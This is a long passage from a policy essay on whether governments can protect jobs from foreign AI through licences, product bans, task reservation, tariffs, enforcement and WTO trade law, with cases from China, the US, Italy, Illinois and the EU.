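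The license delayed Apple's AI in China and brought domestic models into the service. Apple Intelligence, the AI built into Apple's phones and computers, had been available elsewhere for well over a year before Chinese regulators approved it in July 2026. Apple would reportedly work with two Chinese firms, Baidu and Alibaba, according to Tate (2026) in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. By mid-October regulators had cleared Alibaba's models for the service, but Apple had still not launched it in mainland China, as Tate (2026) wrote in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*. Chinese phone owners could use Chinese AI throughout, so the delay could have protected jobs only if Apple's version did something that the local ones did not.

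The system also leaves out most office work, because the duty to register covers services that could sway the public. Using an agent to match invoices inside an accounting firm would probably not require a filing. China designed the license to control what people read, so a license meant to protect workers would have to cover AI that the public never sees.

A government could try to license AI models the way it issues work visas, with a yearly cap. But a visa admits one person, who can do one job, while a single licensed model can serve every accounting firm in the country. The cap would have to apply to the amount of work, so officials would need a unit to measure it, as with the token tax. They would also have to refuse licenses to domestic models, not just foreign ones.

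### Bans on named products

A ban on a named product is the harshest trade measure, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has faced more bans than perhaps any other AI developer. Most have been narrow. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) lists actions by country, most of them from 2025. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, Taiwan from government departments, and the Czech Republic from its public administration, while the Netherlands barred its civil servants from using the app.

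A few regulators cited privacy to extend restrictions beyond government use. Italy, which had briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023, blocked the DeepSeek app. South Korea stopped new downloads of it in February 2025, and downloads resumed by the end of April. A German data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

In the United States, a wider order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products built on DeepSeek. The department issued the order on July 24, 2026, and published it in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) traces it to a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Agencies can apply for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems,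 though the Pentagon had already blocked the chatbot separately. Several states also ban DeepSeek on government devices, and according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*, Tennessee and Alabama have added Manus, an AI agent.

The American order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems does not cover private computers or personal use, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, so it does not affect private businesses such as accounting firms. Even for agencies, the hardest part will be finding DeepSeek inside products that other companies sell. Anyone else can keep using its open models, which are mostly free and widely available in the United States, as Chan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*.

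Governments could extend such a ban to private firms, and the New York Times reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration was debating whether to bar Americans from DeepSeek's services. Under that kind of ban, the accounting firm would switch to an American model. If that model cost three times as much, the reconciliation would cost $3 instead of $1. A ban on one country's products protects workers only if no company at home or in a third country sells something similar, and as of 2026 many do.

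In February 2025, India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, for official work. Its aim was to keep government documents confidential, not to protect jobs. But the request came closer to protecting human work than any of the bans on DeepSeek, because it covered all AI tools. A ministry official who complies has to draft a memo without AI or give it to a colleague, while an Australian official barred from using DeepSeek can switch to another chatbot unless another rule forbids it.

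### Reserving the task for a person

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, turned that idea into law for therapy. Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy offered to the public in the state. They may not let AI talk to clients in a therapeutic way, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

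The Act's prohibition applies equally to a chatbot from Chicago, one from Shenzhen, and an open-weight model that a clinic runs on its own premises. Because the rule covers the conversation with the client, the legislature did not have to address where a model comes from or what it is worth, questions that customs officers cannot answer. The Act is also openly intended, in part, to protect jobs. The state's licensing department, IDFPR, promised in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) to protect patients and the jobs of thousands of providers. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped shape the bill, which passed both chambers unanimously.

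How many jobs such a rule saves depends on which part of the work it reserves. Suppose a government applied one to bookkeeping, where a reconciliation costs $2 with domestic AI and $1 with foreign AI, and a licensed accountant's time to check a finished ledger costs $5.

| Rule | Who does the reconciliation | Total cost | Of which wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Foreign AI | $1 | $0 |
| Ban on foreign AI | Domestic AI | $2 | $0 |
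| An accountant must approve the result | AI and an accountant | $6 | $5 |
| A person must do the work | A bookkeeper | $40 | $40 |

The trade barrier leaves wages at zero. A rule about approval keeps an eighth of the paid work, which probably goes to an experienced accountant, so the junior is no better off. Only the last rule brings back the junior post. Unlike a tariff, it also doesn't need to be raised when AI gets cheaper.

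Illinois reserved therapy sessions for licensed therapists, and a session takes about as long however good the software gets. But the Act lets AI schedule appointments, process bills and insurance claims, and keep therapy notes, with the client's written consent if the therapist records the session. A clinic's billing clerk is therefore as exposed to AI as before. The evidence of lost jobs so far is more about junior programmers and office staff than therapists. Young people whom no firm has hired are unlikely to be the first to get such a law, because they lack the professional association and license that therapists have.

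Customers pay for the protection. In the example, a client with twelve reconciliations a year pays $468 more than with foreign AI, and nearly all of it goes to the bookkeeper as wages. Some voters might accept this transfer from clients to workers. The loss is worse for people who would have bought the service at $1 but won't at $40. A market trader goes back to keeping receipts in a shoebox, and no bookkeeper earns anything from it. Likewise, a person in Illinois who can't afford a therapist may end up with no help, or with a general chatbot that makes no claim to offer therapy. The Act exempts self-help materials that make no such claim, but it is unclear whether a chatbot can count as one.

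Where AI does a job badly, customers may be better off with the rule. The licensing department cited a news report in which a therapy chatbot advised a fictional former addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Therapy clients often can't judge the advice they get, and a mistake can do great harm, so requiring a licensed human has value beyond protecting jobs. That argument is weaker for invoice matching, where a wrong total shows up at the end of the month. As AI improves, the safety argument weakens and job protection has to justify more of the rule's cost.

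A human-only rule also can't protect a firm from foreign competitors that don't follow it. This hardly matters for therapy, since few Illinois clinics export their services. But the furniture maker among the accounting firm's clients competes with a rival abroad. If the law required people to do its bookkeeping, purchasing and design drawings, it would pay $40 for work that costs the rival $1, and the rival's chairs would still enter the country duty-free.

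## Whether the barriers can be enforced

The higher a trade barrier is, the more firms gain by evading it. Suppose the accounting firm does 1,200 reconciliations a year. A 25% tariff on foreign AI adds 25 cents to each one, or $300 a year, which is hardly worth evading. The break-even tariff of 3,900% adds $39 to each, so a firm that hides its AI use saves $46,800 a year. Any tariff high enough to bring back the junior post also gives firms a large incentive to evade it, and so does a ban.

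### Where a government could step in

Officials cannot monitor every office computer, so they would have to work mostly through companies that already handle some part of the trade. Each of those companies controls only its own part.

| Where the government acts | What it can stop | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Network operators | Direct connections to a foreign AI company | Foreign AI inside other software; users who disguise their connection |
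| App stores | Phone apps | Anything that runs in a browser or on an office computer |
| Payment firms | Payments to companies that sell only AI | Free models; AI that a local subsidiary bills as software |
| Cloud providers | Models that run on clouds with a local office | Models on a firm's own computer or on a cloud with no local office |
| Company audits | Any AI inside the company, including downloaded models | Small firms that auditors never visit; work bought from abroad |

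The AI supplier is often the easiest company to enforce a barrier against. A supplier that has or wants customers in a country has good reason to obey its laws. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy in 2023 after the country's data protection authority acted against it.

Network blocks are quick and cheap, but encryption hides everything except the address at the other end. If a firm's accounting package sends a ledger to its vendor, and the vendor passes it to a foreign model, the network operator can see only that the firm uses the accounting package. Cloud companies know more. Irwin and colleagues point out that they already log how much computing each customer uses and whether it goes into training or running models, which is why the token tax's audit scheme relies on them. Only an auditor inside the company can find every kind of AI there, by reading invoices, listing the software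 on its machines and questioning staff, but this takes skilled people and a lot of time.

### Stopping the money

The United States has tried enforcement through payments on a large scale. By the early 2000s many Americans were betting on websites run from places like Antigua, which had challenged American gambling law at the WTO. American police could not close the sites. In the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, Congress targeted payments rather than gamblers, making it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept card payments, bank transfers or checks for bets that federal or state law already prohibited. Congress also directed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules requiring payment companies to identify and block such payments.

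Those rules were not fully binding until June 2010, and they were fairly lenient. Card networks could rely on the codes that identify each merchant's line of business. Banks mostly had to check whether their own business customers ran gambling sites, and nobody had to examine every transfer.

The law worked best on publicly traded companies. PartyGaming, then the leading online poker company, was listed on the London Stock Exchange and earned most of its revenue from Americans. Its shares lost more than half their value in a day when Congress passed the bill, and it left the American market once the president signed it. Its privately owned rivals PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and picked up its customers. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged their founders, among others, with disguising gamblers' deposits as purchases from invented online shops, and both sites stopped taking Americans'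 money. Removing the biggest sites took more than four years and a criminal case, and smaller offshore sites still take American bets.

Payment controls might work better against foreign AI than they did against online poker, because the buyer is usually a business. An accounting firm, for example, needs an invoice to deduct the cost from its profit, and it has a professional reputation to protect. But AI payments are harder to isolate. A bank could refuse every charge from a poker site because the site sold only poker, whereas Microsoft and Google sell AI alongside email, storage and office software, often through a local subsidiary. Blocking payments to them would cut off the firm's email too. Payment controls also wouldn't stop firms from using free open-weight models, since there is no payment to block.

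### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. Economists have used the block to study what happens when programmers suddenly lose an AI tool, and the first results appeared while it was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that Italian output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered.

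That figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program that other people can install. In the group concerned, about 2.4% of users published one on a given day, and the block cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The effect appeared only among users whose profiles named an employer or other organization. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the dip to time that programmers lost looking for a way around the block. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. They averaged about 21 points above the expected level over the week. Use of the less detectable entrances to Tor, a network that conceals its users' location, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.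 A search does not prove that anyone got back into ChatGPT, so these figures are better evidence of interest in evading the block than of success.

Kreitmeir and Raschky soon replaced this very early paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after. This time they found no significant fall in overall output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days of the block, perhaps because the ChatGPT of early 2023 had been giving them faulty code that they had to repair. Experienced users closed fewer bug reports and requests on their projects.

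A later study found the opposite for beginners. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months. Italians' output, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ChatGPT block. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by about 15% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned.

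Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to their longer window, since software work runs in cycles that a few days can miss. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also report a similar fall in the first week alone, roughly the days in which the other paper found none. The two papers also compare Italy with different countries, and one mainly counts actions while the other mainly records whether a user did anything. Bonabi and colleagues used the first-week result to test for evasion. Few people would have set up a VPN so soon, so if evasion had later become common, the effect over the full month should have been weaker than in the first week, but it was not.

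The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that many of the Italian programmers may never have used ChatGPT. The projects studied were also public and often unpaid, and chatbots in 2023 could do far less than agents can now. The episode suggests that even a leaky block can keep many people from using a tool for a month. None of these papers measures hiring, so they can't show whether the block led anyone to hire a junior worker.

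### Countries that AI companies do not serve

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists there used it anyway. They trained a program to recognize ChatGPT's style, including its frequent use of words like "delve," and ran it on summaries of research papers posted online. By August 2023, it flagged about 22% of papers from China, against 11% from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. The gap opened before the first major Chinese chatbot was released to the general public. Among Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was also higher in those with restrictions than in those without.

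Scientists may be an extreme case, because they gain a lot from polished English and tend to be good at finding workarounds. Programmers show the opposite pattern. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates the share of open-source Python code written with AI's help up to 2024 at 24.3% in Germany and 23.2% in France, but 15.4% in Russia and 11.7% in China. Restrictions are only one possible reason for the lower figures. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) reports that China's own government also bars foreign services such as Gemini and Claude, and that domestic products take their place.

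People who evade the barriers also risk getting a worse model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers that offer American models in places where the makers don't sell them. It found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, mostly by authors in China and other restricted regions. Fifteen of the 17 belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four had closed by the time the paper was finished. The researchers bought access from three popular resellers and checked 24 of the models on offer, 11 of which failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. One Google model answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, and about 37% through the resellers.

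A graduate student might put up with sending data to a stranger to get around a block, but an accounting firm probably would not, because it has to answer for its clients' books and would be handing over their bank statements. A block can therefore protect some jobs where mistakes are expensive, even though determined people get past it, as long as the only way past it is this risky.

### Models on the firm's own computer

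Open-weight models are a much better way around the barriers, because a downloaded copy works exactly as its maker published it. Running one is already an ordinary business choice. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports one venture capitalist's estimate that between a fifth and a third of start-ups seeking investment run on open-weight models, and that about four in five of these use a Chinese one.

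To reach companies that run their own models, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced processors and, eventually, chips that report how they are used. These measures might detect a company running the largest open models for thousands of staff. But if a processor sold for video games is enough to match invoices, they would miss the accounting firm unless the register also covered gaming processors.

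The fixed cost of the computer protects some jobs. If it comes to $6,000 a year, including upkeep, the accounting firm would pay $5 for each of its 1,200 reconciliations, compared with $40 for the bookkeeper. A one-person practice with 120 reconciliations a year would pay $50 each, so it would save money by hiring someone by the hour. This protection would shrink if a local company used one machine to sell the same service to many small practices, but that company would need to advertise, which could help officials find it.

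### Finished work from abroad

A ban on foreign AI also does not stop a clinic from sending its receipts abroad and getting back accounts prepared by AI. A government could require a declaration that people did the work, but its auditors have no right to inspect offices in another country.

A country could close this gap by taxing all imported accounting, whether people or AI do the work, and collecting the tax from the buyer, much as the HIRE bill would. But if the foreign company charges the clinic $3 per reconciliation, raising the price to $40 would take a tariff of 40 / 3 − 1, or about 1,233%. At that rate, a human bookkeeper in Manila who charges $15 would cost the clinic $200. The tariff would amount to a near-total ban on foreign accountants.

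### Moving out

Domestic companies can also leave. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that inventive firms tend to move to countries with lower taxes, and they worry that AI companies would do the same. Local accountants are much less mobile, because their clients want someone nearby. But a multinational probably already has an office abroad and can move its bookkeeping there without moving its headquarters. If a rule meant to save six junior jobs leads it to move a finance department of thirty abroad, the country loses the senior jobs as well.

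Moving the servers abroad may have little effect on revenue. Wossnig simulated a country modeled on Britain that rents its AI from a foreign company with a large markup. A 10% levy on the AI value that accounts record in the country raised about 3.7% of national output, whether all the computing took place at home or four-fifths of it was abroad. This follows from Wossnig's definition of the levy, which, like the token tax, ignores the servers' location.

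The main weakness in enforcement is that an AI company can record its income in a low-tax country. In Wossnig's simulation, a fuller set of taxes on AI and robots raises about 7.6% of output if the company cannot shift its income this way and 5.3% if it can do so easily. Competition from open-weight models reduces revenue even more, because it removes the markup and leaves almost nothing to tax. Even without these problems, the simulation offers little evidence that a levy would protect jobs, because the share of tasks that machines can do rises on a schedule fixed in advance. The levy raises revenue but does not keep work from going to AI.

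### Large employers

Supporters of a ban on foreign AI can reply that it could save jobs even if some firms cheat, as long as the employers that do much of the hiring obey. Large companies have legal departments to help them comply, and their auditors, published accounts or disgruntled former employees could reveal violations. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organizations already forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, so evasion of Italy's ChatGPT ban probably took place mainly on private ones.

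Evasion by employees also threatens jobs less than evasion by management. A clerk who secretly uses a chatbot at home may finish early, but a manager who doesn't know about it can't plan for a smaller team. After a year or two, though, the manager may notice how much the team gets done and leave the next vacancy unfilled.

Fines also deter large companies more easily than small ones. If tax officials visit one small firm in twenty each year, only a fine above $936,000 (46,800 / 0.05) will deter a firm that saves $46,800 by evading the barrier, and a fine that size would bankrupt an office of twenty people. A company with a hundred times as much bookkeeping saves $4.68 million. Officials can afford to audit it every year, so a fine of $5 million is enough if they find the AI each time. The companies in Raymond and Dillon's study, which cut junior hiring after adopting Copilot, were multinationals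 of the kind that auditors can reach.

The share of jobs a government could cover by policing only large companies depends on the country. In the United States, companies with at least 500 employees provide roughly half of private-sector jobs. In the EU, companies with 250 or more provide only about a third of jobs in business. A European government would therefore have to police more small firms than an American one to cover the same share of jobs. It also has more reason to want a barrier, because most of the leading AI used in Europe is imported.

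A determined government could probably stop most use of hosted foreign AI inside large companies, and much of their use of downloaded models, which would cover a substantial part of office work. Policing the companies' suppliers would be harder. A bank that obeys the ban can send its reconciliations to a small local contractor that breaks it, and the bank's books will show only a cheaper supplier. The law could make the bank liable for its contractors' violations, as several European countries do when a subcontractor on a building site fails to pay wages. But the bank could then switch to a contractor abroad, since a ban on foreign AI would still allow it to import accounting services.

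## Trade law, retaliation and acting as a bloc

Even if a government gets its tariff on foreign AI to work and enough large employers comply, the countries that sell the AI can challenge it at the WTO. They can also retaliate without bringing a case, by taxing some of the country's exports.

### What governments promised on services

The expired moratorium concerned customs duties alone. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a WTO treaty in force since 1995, is still there, and it reaches almost any measure that affects foreign services. It sorts trade into four modes:

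| Mode | With a human accountant | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | Someone in Manila emails the finished accounts | A model in a foreign data center reconciles the ledger |
| 2. Consumption abroad | The client travels and has the books done there | Some lawyers put online services here, as if the buyer had visited the server |
| 3. Commercial presence | A foreign accounting company opens a local office | A foreign AI company sells through a local subsidiary |
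| 4. Movement of people | A foreign accountant arrives on a work visa | Nothing comparable |

Each member has a schedule listing the services it has agreed to open, mode by mode. In a schedule, "None" means that the government keeps no limits on a service, and "Unbound" means that it has promised nothing. Most governments promised little under Mode 4 because they wanted to control how many foreign workers came in. Foreign AI labor mostly arrives under Mode 1, where governments often promised more because hardly anyone in 1994 could sell much work such as bookkeeping over a telephone line.

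In services that a member has opened, the market access rule forbids quotas, such as caps on the number of suppliers or the volume they sell, and the national treatment rule forbids treating a foreign supplier worse than a domestic supplier of a "like" service. The most-favored-nation rule applies even to services that a member has not opened. It requires the member to give all other members any advantage it gives one of them, apart from listed exemptions and regional trade agreements.

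If the accounting firm's government wrote "None" beside bookkeeping under Mode 1, a tariff on foreign AI alone would break national treatment, and a yearly cap on it would break market access. A token tax that applies equally to domestic and foreign models would probably break neither rule. GATS mostly exempts what governments buy for themselves, so it allows orders like the one removing DeepSeek from American federal agencies. The HIRE bill would be hard to reconcile with America's own schedule because it taxes payments to foreigners but not to Americans. The third rule also complicates the pact of May 2026. The pact's text leaves the EU free to put a duty on Chinese models and spare American ones, but if a model's work counts as a service, the EU ordinarily can't discriminate between the two.

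### Whether a promise about accountants covers AI

In *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, an essay for the Yale Journal of International Law, Chen (2025) thinks the promise countries made by writing "None" beside bookkeeping in 1994 could well cover AI agents, although nobody had them in mind at the time. The reason is a principle called technological neutrality. In a case about online gambling, a WTO panel, the group of experts that first hears a dispute, held that a Mode 1 promise lets foreigners supply the service "through all means of delivery, whether by mail, telephone, Internet etc." A member that wants to exclude a means of delivery has to say so in its schedule.

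This argument has a gap, because mail, telephone and internet deliver work done by a person, while AI replaces the person. A government could say that it opened its market to foreign accountants, however they send their work, but not to machines. However, the United Nations classification that most schedules borrow describes bookkeeping as the sorting and recording of business transactions, without specifying who does it, which probably favors the AI company. If that fails, the company could argue that it sells data processing, which many governments opened more widely than accounting.

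WTO panels decide whether a ledger prepared by AI is "like" one prepared by a person mainly by looking at whether the two compete. Chen gives the example of a country that requires human agents in its call centers and allows AI only as their assistant. A foreign company with a fully automated system could complain that the rule favors other countries' assistant software over its own product. The government would have to answer that the two are different services, which is awkward, since it passed the rule because machines were taking the agents' customers.

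### The gambling case

The panel's remark about the internet comes from the only WTO dispute that closely resembles a ban on remote labor. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, licensed websites that took bets from Americans. In 2003 it complained that American laws against remote betting violated a commitment in the US schedule.

The United States said that it had never committed to opening its betting market. Its schedule of commitments opened "other recreational services (except sporting)," and its negotiators had not meant gambling. The panel, and then the Appellate Body on appeal, interpreted those words using the classification the negotiators had worked from and found that they included gambling. The United States had therefore opened its betting market by accident. Although its laws applied to American websites as well, the Appellate Body treated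 a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which the market access rule forbids.

Under that reasoning, some of the rules that would most help bookkeepers are open to challenge. A law that reserves reconciliations for people applies equally to domestic and foreign AI, but an AI company could argue that it sets a quota of zero on automated bookkeeping from abroad. The government's best reply is that the law sets a qualification, like requiring a license to sign accounts. GATS leaves more room for qualification requirements than for quotas.

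The United States also invoked an exception for measures needed to protect public morals or public order, citing fraud, money laundering and betting by children. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary for this purpose, but ruled against the United States because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A government can't use the exception to restrict foreign companies while exempting its own.

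A ban on foreign AI that left domestic AI alone would fail for the same reason. A country that banned both would have a much better defense, and only that broader ban would give its bookkeepers their jobs back.

The outcome was less encouraging for small countries. The United States kept its laws and in 2007 announced that it would withdraw gambling from its schedule. GATS allows this if the member compensates the affected countries, and the EU, Canada, Japan and others accepted market access commitments in services such as warehousing and couriers. Antigua did not settle. It asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. Because Antigua was too small to hurt the United States with tariffs, they let it suspend protection of American copyrights and patents instead. The WTO gave its final authorization in 2013, and Antigua does not appear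 to have used it.

### The other ways out

The public morals exception might cover measures that protect jobs. Chen proposes that WTO members declare that it covers measures protecting workers from machines, as opposed to those protecting industries from trade. Without such a declaration, relying on the exception would be risky. The related exception for public order applies only to a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Mass unemployment might qualify, but a shortage of junior accounting jobs probably wouldn't.

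The security exception is wider in some respects. It covers measures a government considers necessary for its essential security, in listed circumstances such as supplying its armed forces or an emergency in international relations. The United States has long maintained that only the government concerned can judge this. WTO panels rejected that view in a 2019 case about Russia and again in 2022, when they ruled against American claims that steel tariffs protected national security. A ban on Chinese AI in power stations could fit the exception more easily than one meant to protect clerical jobs.

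The most orderly way out of a trade commitment is to withdraw it, as the United States did with gambling. But gambling was one entry in the US schedule of commitments, and AI does work that falls under many, including accounting, legal services, translation and data processing. A country would owe more compensation with each commitment it withdrew, much of it to the United States.

A worried government would want a safeguard, a temporary barrier against a sudden rise in imports. The rules on goods include one. The services treaty required members to negotiate one by 1998, but they never finished. Some members have argued that they don't need one because they can decline to make commitments in sensitive sectors. Chen points out that this argument is weaker now if a commitment made decades ago covers technology that nobody foresaw.

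### Chen's AI safeguard

Even the safeguard for goods would not help with the accounting firm's lost junior post. It applies to one product at a time and requires "serious injury" to the domestic industry that makes that product. Officials have to weigh sales, output, profits and market share along with employment. An accounting industry that serves more clients with fewer people is doing well on nearly every measure, so the loss of junior posts alone would probably not count as serious injury.

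Chen proposes a separate safeguard for AI, covering goods, services and products that combine the two. Four things would change:

- Actual or threatened job loss would be enough to establish injury.
- A government could act across many sectors at once.
- It would not have to show that the rise in imports was unforeseen.
- Poorer countries would owe no compensation to the exporters they shut out.

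Governments would have to publish their reasons and set a time limit. Chen also wants WTO rules to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, so that a country could restrict only the first. That distinction may be hard to apply, since the accounting firm's agent replaces the junior employee and helps the rest of the staff.

Chen answers critics who think that taxes, welfare and retraining at home would be enough. Chen argues that most countries import their AI and that governments facing sudden job losses will restrict it whatever the rules allow, so it is better to give them a legal way to do so, with conditions. This is a reasonable prediction about governments, but it doesn't establish that the restrictions would help workers. A safeguard is meant to give a domestic industry time to recover, and here that industry would be the country's AI companies rather than workers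 such as bookkeepers.

The proposal looks more useful as legal protection for rules that reserve some tasks for people, whoever owns the AI. A government could use the safeguard to suspend any trade commitment that conflicted with such a rule, without having to win an argument about quotas of zero. For that purpose, it would need a much longer time limit than the safeguard for goods, which normally lasts up to four years and at most eight in a rich country.

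WTO members are unlikely to adopt it soon, because they decide by consensus and the United States, which sells much of the AI in question, would have good reason to object. Chen expects resistance but hopes governments will see AI as a shared risk, like a pandemic, because every economy has workers exposed to it.

### What the United States can do without a court

The WTO's enforcement has weakened so much that its rules may matter less than they seem to. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stall the ruling indefinitely by appealing. The EU, China, Japan, Brazil and some others have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them.

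American law offers a quicker remedy. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign government's conduct and impose tariffs if it is "unreasonable" and burdens American commerce, even if it breaks no treaty. In 2020 a WTO panel found that the Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

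Section 301 became more important on February 20, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law. The same day, according to RegFollower, USTR announced plans to investigate most major trading partners over issues including digital services taxes and discrimination against American technology firms. The law firm White & Case notes in *USTR initiates Section 301 investigations of 16 US trade partners* that Section 301 tariffs are not subject to the practical limits on rate and duration that apply to the stopgap tariffs Trump used next.

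Most of the cases so far concern taxes or rules on big online companies, and none concerns AI labor, but they are still the best guide to how the US government would treat a barrier against American AI.

| Target | American complaint | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A 3% digital services tax | Canada dropped the tax in June 2025 |
| Brazil | Digital trade, the Pix payment system and five other subjects | 25% tariff on certain goods, July 2026; more proposed in November |
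| United Kingdom | Its digital services tax | Threat of 100% tariffs, August 2026 |
| European Union | Fines and rules for American technology companies | Trump announced an investigation, July 2026 |
| 14 economies, including the EU, China, India and Japan | Excess manufacturing capacity | Draft tariffs, November 2026; none in effect |

Canada gave way fastest. Trump broke off trade talks over its tax on a Friday, and that Sunday, a day before the first payments were due, the government announced it would repeal the tax. The rate was 3%, compared with a break-even tariff of 3,900% in the bookkeeping example. Washington was defending its companies' revenue, so a tax that brings back no jobs can provoke as much anger as one that brings jobs back.

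In earlier cases, the United States investigated digital services taxes in several countries from 2019, then held off on tariffs while governments negotiated over taxing multinationals. It closed the cases against Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in November 2021 and those against Turkey and India a year later, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Those talks have since stalled, and the United States is threatening tariffs again. In April 2026 the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said further actions on digital barriers were in draft, according to Hubacker's *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (2026). In June, Trump threatened 100% tariffs on any country with a digital services tax, and in August Greer told The Times that the threat to Britain was not a bluff (InoSMI's *Британия не на шутку разозлила Трампа*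 (2026) carries the interview in Russian).

Brazil's case went furthest. Its central bank runs Pix, a network that lets people send each other money in seconds for free and competes with American card companies. After a yearlong investigation, USTR (2026) found Brazil's measures on digital trade and electronic payments unreasonable, along with others on subjects from ethanol to illegal logging. Because the case covered so many complaints, nobody can tell how much of the 25% is due to Pix. Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* reported that in late November Washington proposed a 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and new charges on sugar, and that Brazil was considering retaliation. Pix is a public service that people choose because it is good and free, so a government that builds a free national AI model can't be sure of avoiding US trade penalties,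 even if it does nothing to block foreign models.

The United States also gets countries to promise in advance not to discriminate against American companies. South Korea's recent trade deal commits it not to do so in its digital rules, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that wants a much broader Section 301 case on digital barriers. Malaysia and Cambodia agreed in October 2025 not to charge digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Washington obtains such deals by offering lower tariffs. Under the draft tariffs on manufacturing, Vietnam's rate would fall from 35% to 20%, India's from 25% to 17% and Singapore's from 20% to 10% if each signed a trade agreement, Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports. India is one of the countries with the most freedom to put a duty on foreign AI, and it would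 probably have to give up some of that freedom to get the lower rate.

An exporting country could face retaliatory tariffs worth more than the AI imports it blocks. Suppose its firms spend $1 billion a year on American AI and it sells $30 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 25% tariff on those goods comes to $7.5 billion, 7.5 times what its firms spend on American AI. If a furniture maker loses its American orders, its accounting firm may lose a client and have less bookkeeping to do, whether people or AI do it.

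These threats deter only barriers that hurt American companies. Washington is unlikely to punish a country for shutting out DeepSeek. China has kept most American AI out for years and has enough leverage against the US to continue.

### Acting as a bloc

A group of countries has more leverage than any one of them. The EU did not back down after Trump's June threat, which came a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with him (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). Since 2023 it has also had a law that lets it answer economic pressure with its own restrictions, including on services.

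A bloc could also close one of the gaps in enforcement. France can't easily stop a clinic in Lyon from sending its receipts to a Polish company that uses AI, because EU law protects trade in services between members. A rule for the whole EU could cover both countries, though the clinic could still send its receipts to a company outside the EU, such as one in Manila.

The hard part of acting as a bloc is agreeing on the rule. An EU-wide tax needs the consent of every member state, and a proposal for a common digital services tax failed in 2019 because a few states objected. A trade measure needs only a qualified majority, but the EU has promised the United States not to charge duties on electronic transmissions. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that USTR said it might impose fees or restrictions on foreign services and named European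 companies that could suffer, including the software company SAP and Mistral AI, France's leading AI developer. Several countries could also form a new bloc, but GATS lets members of a regional agreement favor each other only if they don't raise their overall barriers against other countries.

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) offers a way for countries to coordinate without negotiating tariff rates. Under the original scheme, which goes back to the investor Warren Buffett, a country's exporters receive a certificate for each unit they export, which they can sell, and importers use up one certificate for each unit they import. The certificate's price acts as a tariff on importers and a subsidy to exporters. Kranz adapts the scheme to targets for domestic production of strategic goods such as chips, and treats a customs union like the EU as a single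 country.

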